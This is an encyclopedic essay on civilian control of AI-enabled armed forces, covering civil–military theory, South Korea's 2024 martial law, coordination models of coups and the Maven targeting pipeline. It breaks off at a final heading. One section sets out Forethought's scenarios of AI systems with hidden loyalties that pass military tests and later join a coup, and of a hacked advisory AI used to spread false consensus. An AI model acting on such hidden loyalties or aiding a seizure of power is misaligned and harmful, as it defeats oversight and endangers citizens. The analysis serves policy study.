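# Civilian control of AI-enabled armed forces and of their software

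## What civilian control of armed forces means

Civilian control of the armed forces is the rule that lawful political authority, rather than officers or suppliers, decides when and how a state uses armed force. In a democracy, that authority lies with elected politicians and the officials they appoint. In its broadest form, which the historian Richard Kohn describes in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997), the principle means that people outside the professional military make or approve every decision about national security, from going to war to punishing a sentry who falls asleep on duty. Commanders choose tactics and run their own units only because civilians have left those jobs to them. Kohn adds that democracy requires civilian control, which undemocratic countries can also have.

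A force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, and the rule addresses this old problem. The United States and France struggled with it in the twentieth century, as did the Soviet Union and China, and Kohn notes that military regimes still ruled at least seventy countries in the late 1980s. In *Right or Wrong?*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2025) still treats it as the central concern of his field. A society needs a military that can beat its enemies but is obedient enough, and of the right size, to pose no threat at home. Shrinking the army until it could never stage a coup may also leave it unable to stop an invasion.

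Artificial intelligence affects this problem in two ways. First, militaries are acquiring weapons and command software that do work soldiers and staff officers used to do, so a few operators might come to control a large force. Second, private companies build much of the software and may keep control of the programs, computers or data it needs to work. Whether civilian control survives either change depends on what sustained it before, which scholars have disagreed about for decades.

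### Huntington, Feaver and the work of oversight

The best-known account of civilian control is Samuel Huntington's, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when to use force and for what ends, officers plan and run the operations, and neither side interferes in the other's work. This autonomy is supposed to keep officers politically neutral, because a corps with a secure profession and its own standards has little reason to seek political patrons. Subjective control secures obedience by binding officers to one civilian group, such as a party, a class or a branch of government, whose interests they then share. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* explains that Huntington much preferred objective control, which he thought took the military out of politics and left it a better fighting force.

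Kohn finds objective control paradoxical because the more autonomy officers have, the less civilians actually control. It may keep the army out of politics while weakening civilian control of military affairs. The political scientist Risa Brooks (2020) opens *Paradoxes of Professionalism* with the example of the review of the war in Afghanistan that Barack Obama ordered in 2009. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force there, and other senior officers pressed for a counterinsurgency campaign with more troops. According to accounts Brooks cites, they underplayed the political limits on such a campaign and showed little interest in alternatives. Ten years later, McChrystal said that the war had been the civilian leadership's responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the extra troops. Nobody disobeyed an order, but the president had fewer real choices than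 the chain of command would suggest.

Feaver treats civilians as employers (principals) and officers as the experts who work for them (agents) and know more about the work than they do. He then asks whether the officers are "working" or "shirking", and how far civilians should go in checking. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver's book *Armed Servants* argues that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War. They habitually intruded on military business and the officer corps became more political, yet the United States prevailed. That counts heavily against Huntington's claim about what won the Cold War, but less against objective control as advice, because one country's success without it is little evidence of how it would have worked.

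Civilians keep their authority over the military even when they know less than its officers. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a chain in which the public delegates power to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. It quotes Feaver's summary of democratic theory: "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". But civilians need some way to find out what the military is doing, and AI may make that harder. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Brooks expects that civilian appointees will need technical training to question military plans, and that they will have more reason to suspect officers of hiding behind a machine's output. She offers no case in which this has already happened.

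Her more recent article treats civilian control as mainly a matter of such questioning. Open disobedience is rare in democratic militaries, argues Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, so the fact that officers follow orders tells us little. What matters is whether elected leaders, with competent staff behind them, routinely scrutinise what the military plans and does. She sets out what each side owes the others:

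- **The public** owes the military attention, which includes criticism. Admiration is a poor substitute, and in a 2023 survey by the US Army's recruiting command half the respondents said they knew little or nothing about military service.
- **Civilian leaders** owe time, investment in civilian expertise, a hearing for advice they dislike, and honest explanations to voters.
- **Officers** owe candid advice, abstention from party politics, and a willingness to investigate their own institution's failures.

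Civilians can control a military without overseeing it well. In India, civil servants are firmly in charge of the military, but Brooks, drawing on the scholar Anit Mukherjee, reports that some discount what officers tell them, and that procurement and defence planning have suffered as a result.

### Three ways for control to fail

Civilian control can break down through disobedience, misuse or dependence. The remedies for these failures interfere with one another, so it helps to distinguish between the failures.

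Most of the literature focuses on one kind of failure, disobedience, in which officers defy or evade lawful civilian authorities. A coup is the extreme form. A milder example is the crisis of 1951, when General Douglas MacArthur would not stop disagreeing in public with President Truman's policy in the Korean War.

In a case of misuse, officers obey a civilian leader who uses the armed forces for unlawful ends, perhaps against an opposition party or a court. If a leader already in office uses them to seize power unlawfully, this is a self-coup.

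Dependence arises when a third party, such as a supplier or a foreign state, holds something the forces cannot work without. Even if ministers and generals are all loyal and law-abiding, the decision to fight may then rest partly with that third party. The theories above offer little help here, because Huntington and Feaver wrote about civilians and officers, and Brooks adds the public. Her War on the Rocks essay comes closest, because it predicts that officers and technology companies will compete over whose expertise counts, but a company that can withhold a working system has power beyond its expertise.

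The standard remedy for military disobedience can make it easier for civilians to misuse the armed forces. Huntington, as quoted by the Ashbrook Center, wanted an officer corps that would serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". Suppose a president wins office fairly, loses the next election, and orders the army to close the legislature before it can certify the result. Officers who have been taught throughout their careers that a civilian's purposes are none of their business will be poorly prepared to refuse. Subjective control offers even less protection if the officers owe their posts to the president's party.

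A defender of Huntington can correctly reply that the word "legitimate" excludes this president. But then somebody in uniform has to judge whether the president's authority is still legitimate, and that is the kind of political judgement that, on Brooks's reading, Huntington wanted officers to keep out of their thinking. Kohn's formula has the same weakness. He asks the military for "unhesitating loyalty to the system of government" and for obedience to whoever exercises legal authority. In ordinary times both require the same conduct, but in a self-coup an officer has to choose between them, possibly within hours.

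Kohn would guard against misuse by making the forces answer to the whole government, not only to the president or prime minister. The legislature votes the money and investigates mistakes, and the courts punish individual officers who break the law. *The Officer and Society* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) likewise describes the American military as subject to all three branches of the national government. Kohn also wants standing forces to be as small as security permits and not used to keep internal order except in dire emergencies. He says an army of citizen-soldiers was historically one of the best counterweights, because anyone planning a revolt knew that such troops might not obey.

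Each of these safeguards has a drawback. Kohn concedes that divided authority lets officers play one group of civilians off against another, which encourages disobedience. Huntington went further in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956), arguing that the provisions the American Framers wrote to guarantee civilian control had come to obstruct it.

Machines sharpen this conflict. A force of machines that carried out every properly authenticated order would end mutiny in the units it replaced, but it would also remove the soldiers who might have refused to close the legislature. Designers could build the machines to reject unlawful orders, but someone would have to define "unlawful" in advance and write it into the software. Whoever did that would gain power over the force, so a safeguard against misuse would create dependence. Evidence of better obedience is therefore not, by itself,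 evidence of better civilian control. The three failures need not be equally likely. In an established democracy, a supplier's refusal may be more common than a self-coup.

### Weapons, command systems, weights and compute

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It works from sensor data and a stored description of what counts as a target, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025), the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System and the Army's Patriot air defence system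 can both engage targets without further human intervention if their operators allow it, but neither contains AI in the modern sense.

An AI command system is software that uses AI to combine data, propose targets or plans, and pass approved orders to units or weapons. Bradley Boyd, a former US Army officer, describes how one might work. A remotely piloted drone recognises targets and sends their details to a command centre. Software there matches weapons to targets, of which there are perhaps thousands, and after a decision it sends a firing order to a missile battery. The battery's own software shows its crew where to move and when to fire. In a more ambitious version, a commander orders the system to establish air superiority, and the system breaks that aim into tasks by itself.

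Command systems probably matter more for civilian control than any single weapon. Brooks imagines the commander of a carrier strike group telling an AI system to "protect the carrier". Such an order would bypass the subordinate commanders who coordinate the ship's defence today. Such a system could also let a president command the forces through fewer officers, for good purposes or bad ones.

The AI in these systems consists of models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Compute means the chips and data centres on which models train and run. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable compute can run the model, but a defence ministry with only one of them cannot. Weights are a file that a person can copy, steal or delete,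 while compute is heavy equipment that needs a building and a power supply.

Models also behave less predictably than older software. Boyd explains that a conventional program gives the same output for the same input, whereas an AI model works with probabilities and becomes less reliable as conditions move away from its training data. War often produces such conditions. An official who has watched a system follow a lawful order a hundred times in testing has some evidence of how it behaves, but still does not know what it will do in a crisis nobody rehearsed.

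### Human control and civilian control

Most public argument about military AI concerns human control, which is a person's ability to understand, approve or stop a use of force. This is easily confused with civilian control, but human control can be complete even when civilian control has collapsed. For example, a colonel who has joined a mutiny and is shelling the presidential palace might study every target, approve every shot himself and be able to halt the guns at any moment.

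The reverse can happen too. A cabinet with the legislature's backing might lawfully order a navy to switch on an autonomous defence system that then fires without further human approval. People may object on legal or moral grounds, but the proper authority decided to use force this way.

The usual ways of classifying military AI do not record whose orders the operator follows. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, sorts systems by whether they take part directly in lethal force and by how much decision-making moves from people to machines, which is sensible for its purpose but leaves this out. The study also warns that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". A tired operator who approves whatever appears on the screen gives an elected government very little control, even if he is loyal to it.

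International negotiations have also focused on human control. On 21 November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially harmful arms, finished a review conference in Geneva. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Rules like these could save many lives in war, but the mutinous colonel would not break them, because they don't cover weapons aimed by hand.

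Civilian control depends partly on human control, because a minister cannot stop a weapon that no human being can stop. Ariel Conn, writing alongside Boyd, argues that looking for human control only at the moment of use will often fail, because that is when an autonomous system is most autonomous. In her view, people have the most control much earlier, during political decisions, early design and development, and their role then shifts towards testing the system and training its users. If she is right, civilians have to exercise much of their authority before delivery, when they decide what to buy and what tests it must pass. The supplier's engineers are also making choices about the system during that period, and they usually understand it better than the officials do.

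## Why misuse of an army has needed many willing people

A leader who plans to misuse an army cannot be sure beforehand that soldiers will obey, because they decide on the day, whereas engineers settle much of a machine's behaviour before anyone uses it. Neither a colonel plotting a coup nor a president planning a self-coup can occupy a parliament alone. Both need pilots, drivers, signallers and police, and they need the commanders of other units at least to stay in barracks. Any of these people can refuse, stall, do the job badly or warn the intended victims.

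The protection a country gets from needing many willing soldiers depends on how they decide whether to obey. If every soldier followed only his own conscience, an abusive order that needed thousands of them would almost never be carried out. But soldiers also watch what others do, and a few well-placed people can sometimes bring a whole army with them. Research on coups emphasizes this influence, which makes an army's size a poor guide to how hard it is to misuse.

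### Joining the side that will win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh starts his book *Seizing Power* from the confusion of a coup in progress. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground find it hard to tell whether the coup will succeed, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Soldiers therefore try to work out which side will win and join it. A review in War on the Rocks treats this behaviour as the book's most important insight.

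Game theorists call such a situation a coordination game, meaning that each player's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. Take a battalion commander who hears at midnight that other units are marching on the capital. Suppose he has no strong view of the government, and that losing would be equally bad for him on either side. He should join the coup if he thinks it has a better than even chance, and otherwise oppose it. But the other commanders are making the same calculation about him, and the coup's chances depend mostly on what they all do. Because they act on their expectations, the coup succeeds if they all expect it to succeed and fails if they all expect it to fail, even though the army's opinion of the government is the same in both cases. Conscience still matters, since an officer with strong convictions would want better odds before acting against them, but even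 he may give way once the result looks certain.

Plotters therefore need to make success look certain and to show every officer that the others think so too. Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If a general telephones ten commanders one at a time to say that the army is behind him, each may wonder what the other nine heard. If he says it on national television, they all know that the others heard the same thing, which helps explain why plotters so often try to seize the broadcasting station early.

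Singh found that higher rank among coup plotters correlates strongly with success, Australian Outlook reports. Coordination may explain this, since generals can call commanders to a meeting and send orders through the normal channels, while a group of sergeants first has to fight for attention. A coup by generals can therefore look like a decision of the whole army.

The correlation might also come from timing, because generals may be better at judging when to move. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models plotters as acting as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the share of coups that succeed mainly reflects how much risk plotters will accept. Capozza thinks this is why the share is near one half and has barely changed even as attempts have become rarer. If he is right, a technology that made coups easier would first lead to more attempts, and the success rate could stay flat.

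In the same model, people strengthen a coup through their arms, their command over others and their closeness to the target, and extra numbers alone add nothing. This follows from how Capozza builds the model, so it is not independent evidence, but it fits Singh's account. The people whose consent matters most are those who could stop the coup.

In a self-coup, the leader already holds office and gives orders through the usual channels, which soldiers are used to obeying. An officer takes a risk by refusing early, rather than by joining early as in an ordinary coup, and he would like to know that others will refuse too. A president should therefore find it easier than a colonel to get troops moving. South Korea's president got troops to move, but his attempt still failed.

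### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, for the first time in more than four decades, according to CBS News. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been impeaching his officials and cutting his budget. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to keep its members from voting.

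Yoon's orders appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, a translation of the judgment that removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Soldiers arrived in the Assembly grounds by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Too few members had gathered to hold a vote, and he wanted to prevent one. He told army special forces, among others, to "break down the door" and drag out the people inside. He called the national police commissioner six times, and the commissioner ordered a complete blockade. Some members climbed over fences, and others never got in.

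Lawmakers and citizens blocked the troops, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Newsday reported that within hours enough members had got past the soldiers and police, and they voted unanimously to revoke the declaration.

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The phrase is important but thin evidence for the view that human soldiers are a safeguard. The judges used it while explaining why the plan's failure did not excuse Yoon. They gave no count of refusals in the ruling they read out, and did not say whether the soldiers held back out of principle, from fear of ending up on the losing side, or because nobody had given them clear orders.

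In the criminal judgment of 19 February 2026, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason"*, the judges found that Yoon had decided only two days beforehand to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary. They thought the measures too crude to have been planned for long. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, worked out the details and kept many of them to himself. He worried about secrecy and possible resistance, so he only hinted at the commanders' missions, and they guessed at what he meant. They believed that as soldiers they had to obey, but they also thought that what Kim described might never happen.

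Kim faced a problem common to any plotter who relies on human subordinates. Somebody might refuse or leak the plan if he explained it, but his commanders would be unsure what he wanted if he hid it. The head of the Capital Defense Command, whose troops had orders to enter the Assembly grounds, intended to have them guard the area around the main building. The court still treated this as carrying out Yoon's and Kim's instructions, but it fell short of dragging legislators out of the chamber. Machines would have spared Kim the problem, because nobody has to tell a machine what its task is for.

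Some of these findings may change. The district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon still argues that declaring martial law is not in itself insurrection and that he meant it as a warning to the opposition.

Soldiers and police carried out several of Yoon's other orders. Troops entered the election commission's building, took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. The police commissioner, Cho Ji-ho, enforced the blockade, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from his post because he had clearly known that Yoon's orders were unlawful. The military had also flown drones into North Korea. On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court held that Yoon and his defence minister had wanted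 to provoke Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, and it cut Yoon's sentence for the flights from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) lists the former head of the Drone Operations Command among the defendants.

The drone flights should worry anyone who relies on soldiers to refuse orders. Sending drones over a hostile neighbour looks like ordinary military work, takes far fewer people than occupying a parliament, and doesn't bring them face to face with a crowd. The crews may have had no reason to connect the flights with a plan against the Assembly, and people can refuse an order on principle only if they recognise that something is wrong with it.

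South Korean courts have since sent subordinates somewhat mixed signals about how closely to examine their orders. The insurrection judgment held that a person who takes part in the violence is guilty of insurrection only if he shared the aim of disrupting the constitutional order, though he may be guilty of lesser crimes. This is fair to a soldier who did not know of that aim, but it also gives him less reason to ask questions. The Seoul High Court was firmer in April 2026, in a case that partly concerned misleading press guidance. It held that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, as The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* explains.

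### How far numbers protect

An order that needs more people may be more likely to fail, because any of them might refuse. Suppose an order needs *n* people, none of whom can be replaced, and each refuses independently with probability *r*. The order then succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. If each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing, an order that needs ten people succeeds about 90 percent of the time. One that needs a thousand people succeeds about 0.004 percent of the time, or roughly once in 23,000 attempts.

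On these assumptions, cutting a force from a thousand people to ten would destroy a nearly perfect safeguard. But this result depends mostly on the assumption that people decide independently, which Singh's account gives good reason to doubt. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that everybody comes to expect success and complies, and that otherwise people decide independently as before. The probability that all *n* people comply is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99^*n*.

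| Indispensable people | Success if all decide independently | Success with a 10% chance that all comply together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 10% |

Past about a thousand people, adding more does almost nothing to prevent misuse of an army, because the order can succeed only if everyone moves together. A legislature that wanted to be safer would gain more by making it less likely that soldiers generally expect such an order to succeed than by recruiting another ten thousand of them.

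A commander also rarely needs every one of his soldiers. If he needs any 1,000 and can call on 1,100, about eleven will refuse at a 1 percent refusal rate, and he will practically always have enough. The protection then comes from the few people he cannot replace at short notice, perhaps the commander of the nearest brigade or the officer who runs the communications network. So the thousand independent vetoes in the first calculation probably never existed, and comparing a thousand soldiers with ten operators exaggerates how much protection automation would remove.

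Automating part of an army could also make human commanders more likely to join a coup, because automated units can move on command regardless of who is winning. In an invented example, seven units are stationed around a capital, each with a human commander. The most willing commander will join a coup once three units have moved, the next once four have moved, and so on up to nine. Nobody will go first, so nothing happens. Adding three automated units that obey the plotter would change this. They would move on command, the most willing commander would see three units in motion and join, the next would see four and join, and soon all ten units would be on the plotter's side, although no commander had changed his mind about the government. Automating a minority of a force could therefore bring the rest of it into a coup. Automated units that reliably refused to take part could have the opposite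 effect, because everyone would know from the start that the plotter could not win them over.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make it possible to seize power with hardly any human support. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the report. They point out that even dictators have needed soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. They describe three risk factors that could remove this check.

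Institutions might replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever is in charge. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers because tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state wants them to obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. According to Forethought, today's military AI follows instructions and its human operators are responsible for legal compliance, so removing the operators also removes their legal judgement.

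AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, perhaps to the head of the company that built them. They would pass the military's tests, serve normally for years and then take part in a coup when that person told them to. The third risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack into other people's military machines, or to design and build military machines of their own before anyone noticed. This is the only risk factor that does not require governments or armed forces to have already deployed AI widely.

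The risk factors can strengthen one another. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and then whether those systems would support him. A company head whose AI staff obeyed only him could have them put hidden loyalties into the next generation of models without any human engineer finding out.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, as Forethought's report says. The report is about systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots good enough to replace human soldiers completely. It acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but says that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. If capable software arrives well before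 capable robots, robot armies would come later, but AI hacking and planning might not.

In one scenario in the report, which needs no robots, officers throughout a military have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack into it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the general on television, perhaps more effectively, since each officer would be hearing from a source he consults every day. The scenario fits the research on coups more closely than the robot scenarios do, because it works by changing what soldiers expect. The plan would be fragile, though, because it works only if one system dominates, the plotters get into it unnoticed, and officers don't check with colleagues.

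### What would still stand in the way

A plotter whose machines can take a parliament building may still be unable to hold the country. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The rest of the army may be far away and still mostly human. A few hundred machines may be enough if its commanders believe the capital is lost and accept the result, but they have less reason to join the plotter if they think he controls only those machines.

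Machines also need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and the crews who provide them could stop work. How much a strike would help depends on how long the crisis lasts. In South Korea, parliament voted to lift martial law within hours of its declaration. Drones that technicians had charged and armed that afternoon for a routine exercise could have completed a mission before the technicians understood what was happening. A strike would matter much more in the following weeks, when the plotter would have to keep the force running in several cities.

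Civil servants matter over a similar period. They collect taxes, pay pensions and run the ports, and they can slow all of this down if they dislike a new ruler. Forethought replies that AI could take over these jobs too, so that strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force. That would require much more automation than a one-night coup with a few robots. A plotter who had automated only the army would still depend on many people.

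Public resistance is harder to judge, because crowds succeed partly by influencing the soldiers who face them. In Seoul, people could get in the way of armed troops because most of those troops did not want to hurt them. A machine ordered to clear the street would have no such reluctance, so the same crowd might barely slow it down. But the crowd could still influence human units that had not yet chosen a side. If those units saw pictures of machines firing on civilians, they could become convinced that the plotter would fail, or that they should make sure of it.

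As long as most of the army and civil service are human, these obstacles make it unlikely that one person could take over a country with AI and no human help, which is the extreme version of the argument. They are less of a barrier to a leader who already holds office. He does not need to win over the people who run the tax office or the power station, because they already work for him, and he may need force for only one evening against one institution.

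### Mutinies, guards and party officials

More than two hundred coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. Some of the governments that fell might have survived if their tanks had been programmed to reject orders from mutinous officers. A country whose generals have repeatedly thrown out elected politicians could reasonably want such tanks, even at some extra risk that a future president would misuse them. An established democracy with no recent mutinies would take on a similar risk for much less benefit.

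In January 2026 a South Korean court sentenced the former prime minister Han Duck-soo to 23 years in prison for his part in the martial law plan, which it called a palace coup or "insurrection from above". The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rules Dec. 3 martial law was insurrection* (2026) reports that the judges considered this more dangerous than the military coup of December 1979. They reasoned that an elected leader who breaks the constitution damages trust in democracy itself and, if he succeeds, will inevitably become a dictator. The judges were not estimating how often each kind of coup occurs, so a country that has had several military coups and no self-coups might still have more to fear from its officers.

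Rulers who distrust their officers have long kept another armed body outside the army's chain of command. A plotter then has to win over more commanders, each of whom has more reason to doubt that the others will join. But such a force can also shield the ruler from the law. When investigators tried to arrest Yoon in January 2025, he used the Presidential Security Service to keep them out of his residence. *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years* (Song, 2026) reports the court's finding that he had treated the service's members as if they were private forces. The Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence in July 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The guard only delayed the investigators, and Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, dates Yoon's arrest under a judge's warrant to 19 January.

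An automated guard could be more dangerous, because its machines would never hesitate over an arrest warrant. Forethought warns that a head of state might abuse procurement rules to build such a guard and later use it for a coup. The report suggests dividing autonomous weapons among many officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to any large group of them. Either rule would deliberately require the cooperation of several people, even when the work could be done without them. It would work only if those people were free to refuse, and they might rarely refuse a president who had appointed them all.

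A ruling party can try to control an army by posting political officers, or commissars, alongside its commanders. This very direct form of what Huntington called subjective control is meant to keep officers loyal to the party whether or not the party is acting lawfully. Commissars know their officers and can notice when a colonel has started to avoid them or to meet the wrong people. They would have much more trouble judging whom an automated unit would obey in a crisis, because they would have to examine the software themselves or trust the engineers who wrote it.

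## How a political decision reaches a weapon through an AI command system

More and more of an elected government's orders pass through software before they reach a weapon. A president who orders an attack seldom chooses what each missile hits. Officers and analysts turn the order into targets, and American forces now do much of this work on the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, about ten times as many as it could have managed before.

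### From the president's aim to the damage report

Suppose a president orders the armed forces to stop a hostile state from firing missiles at merchant ships, and says he wants few civilian deaths. The defence secretary, also a civilian, then approves rules of engagement, which define what the forces may attack and under what conditions. One rule might forbid strikes within 300 metres of a hospital unless a four-star commander consents. So far, civilians have made all the decisions and expressed them in words.

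Staff must then put the president's rule into software by loading the hospitals onto the map, setting the distance and deciding whose account can approve an exception. Maven can limit each user's data and controls by role and clearance, as Probasco explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Whoever sets up the accounts therefore helps decide who can approve a strike. If staff load an old list of hospitals, officers could break the rule while believing they are following it.

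The staff also need data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. A defence secretary looking at the finished map is unlikely to know which sources are missing or out of date.

Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, then search the drone video and satellite pictures. Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. These models usually give each object a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an object gets a box. Say the coast in the example holds 100 missile launchers and 10,000 lorries. At a low threshold the model might mark 90 of the launchers and 2 percent of the lorries, so the analysts would face 290 boxes, 200 of them around lorries. At a higher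 threshold it might mark 70 launchers and 0.2 percent of the lorries, for 90 boxes, 20 of them around lorries. The low threshold finds 20 more launchers but gives tired analysts 180 more lorries to rule out. Which is better depends on how the president weighs the danger to ships from missed launchers against the danger to drivers whose lorries are mistaken for launchers, but he will probably never hear that anyone made the choice.

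The analysts are there to catch objects the system has misidentified, such as lorries. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes older tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. Maven's training images were mostly of deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Newer models are probably better, but the gap shows why analysts need time to check properly.

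Staff next discard the targets that they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest by priority. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or batteries that could strike it and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking is only advice, but a hurried user may well take the top option. If the default ranking favours speed, that user could choose a fast weapon with a large warhead over a slower one that would have spared a neighbouring house.

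In the version of Maven that Probasco studied, a strike request goes to the chain of command for approval. The approver is normally an officer, and a civilian sees an individual target only if the rules of engagement reserve that kind of target for civilian approval. Once the request is approved, the user can send the order from the same screen. A crew fires the weapon, drones or satellites film the result, and analysts can store their damage assessment in Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another. Those people slowed the process, but each had a chance to notice a problem.

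In the example, the civilians set the aim and the rules at the beginning and read a summary at the end. They also have authority over the software as a programme. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered Stanley's office to take over all oversight of Maven. A civilian in Feinberg's position could ask for a list of the thresholds and defaults and who had set them, and would probably learn more from it than from looking at a few dozen targets, since a single setting affects thousands.

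He would have to keep asking, however. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors revised Maven in 90-day cycles. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. This is a good way to build software that works, but the settings an official examines in spring may have been replaced by autumn.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

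Probasco reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history. The comparison probably overstates Maven's wartime performance, because the corps achieved its result in exercises, where nobody was trying to jam its links or kill its analysts. But the software has improved considerably since then. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official credits large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

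Faster targeting lets a military use fewer people or attack more targets. In Iran, the Pentagon seems to have used it to attack more targets. Maven reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Many people therefore still work on American targeting, but Maven has reduced the number needed for any one decision. That number matters more for civilian control than the total, because a plotter or an abusive leader needs only the people involved in his own orders.

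It also leaves those people less time. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If only five of them had authority to approve a strike, each would have 18 seconds. The first day in Iran averaged one target every 86 seconds, but planners had presumably picked many of those targets well before the war, so the average is a poor measure of how long anyone thought about them.

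Ratios of drones to operators can also mislead unless they come with an account of what the operators have to decide. The American company Anduril describes its Altius drones as working in teams under one human operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to attack each target the drone finds. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could correct their course after losing the radio link, but its operators still selected the final groups of targets by hand. One person can supervise many drones in flight but become a bottleneck when several find targets at once.

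Both kinds of figure also leave out most of the people involved in a strike, such as those who launch the aircraft, load the missiles, repair the engines and bring up fuel. Suppose a campaign needs 10,000 such people as well as the old targeting cell of 2,000. Cutting the cell to 20 would reduce the total by about a sixth, from 12,000 to 10,020, and a ruler would still need thousands of people to do their jobs.

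But those thousands may not know what they are helping to do. A missile crew receives coordinates and a time, while the analysts in the targeting cell can see that the coordinates belong to an opposition broadcaster, and their legal adviser can say that the strike is a crime. Automated targeting could put many more soldiers in the position of the South Korean drone crews, because it removes the analysts and legal advisers first and leaves the uninformed crews in place.

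### What Directive 3000.09 asks of people

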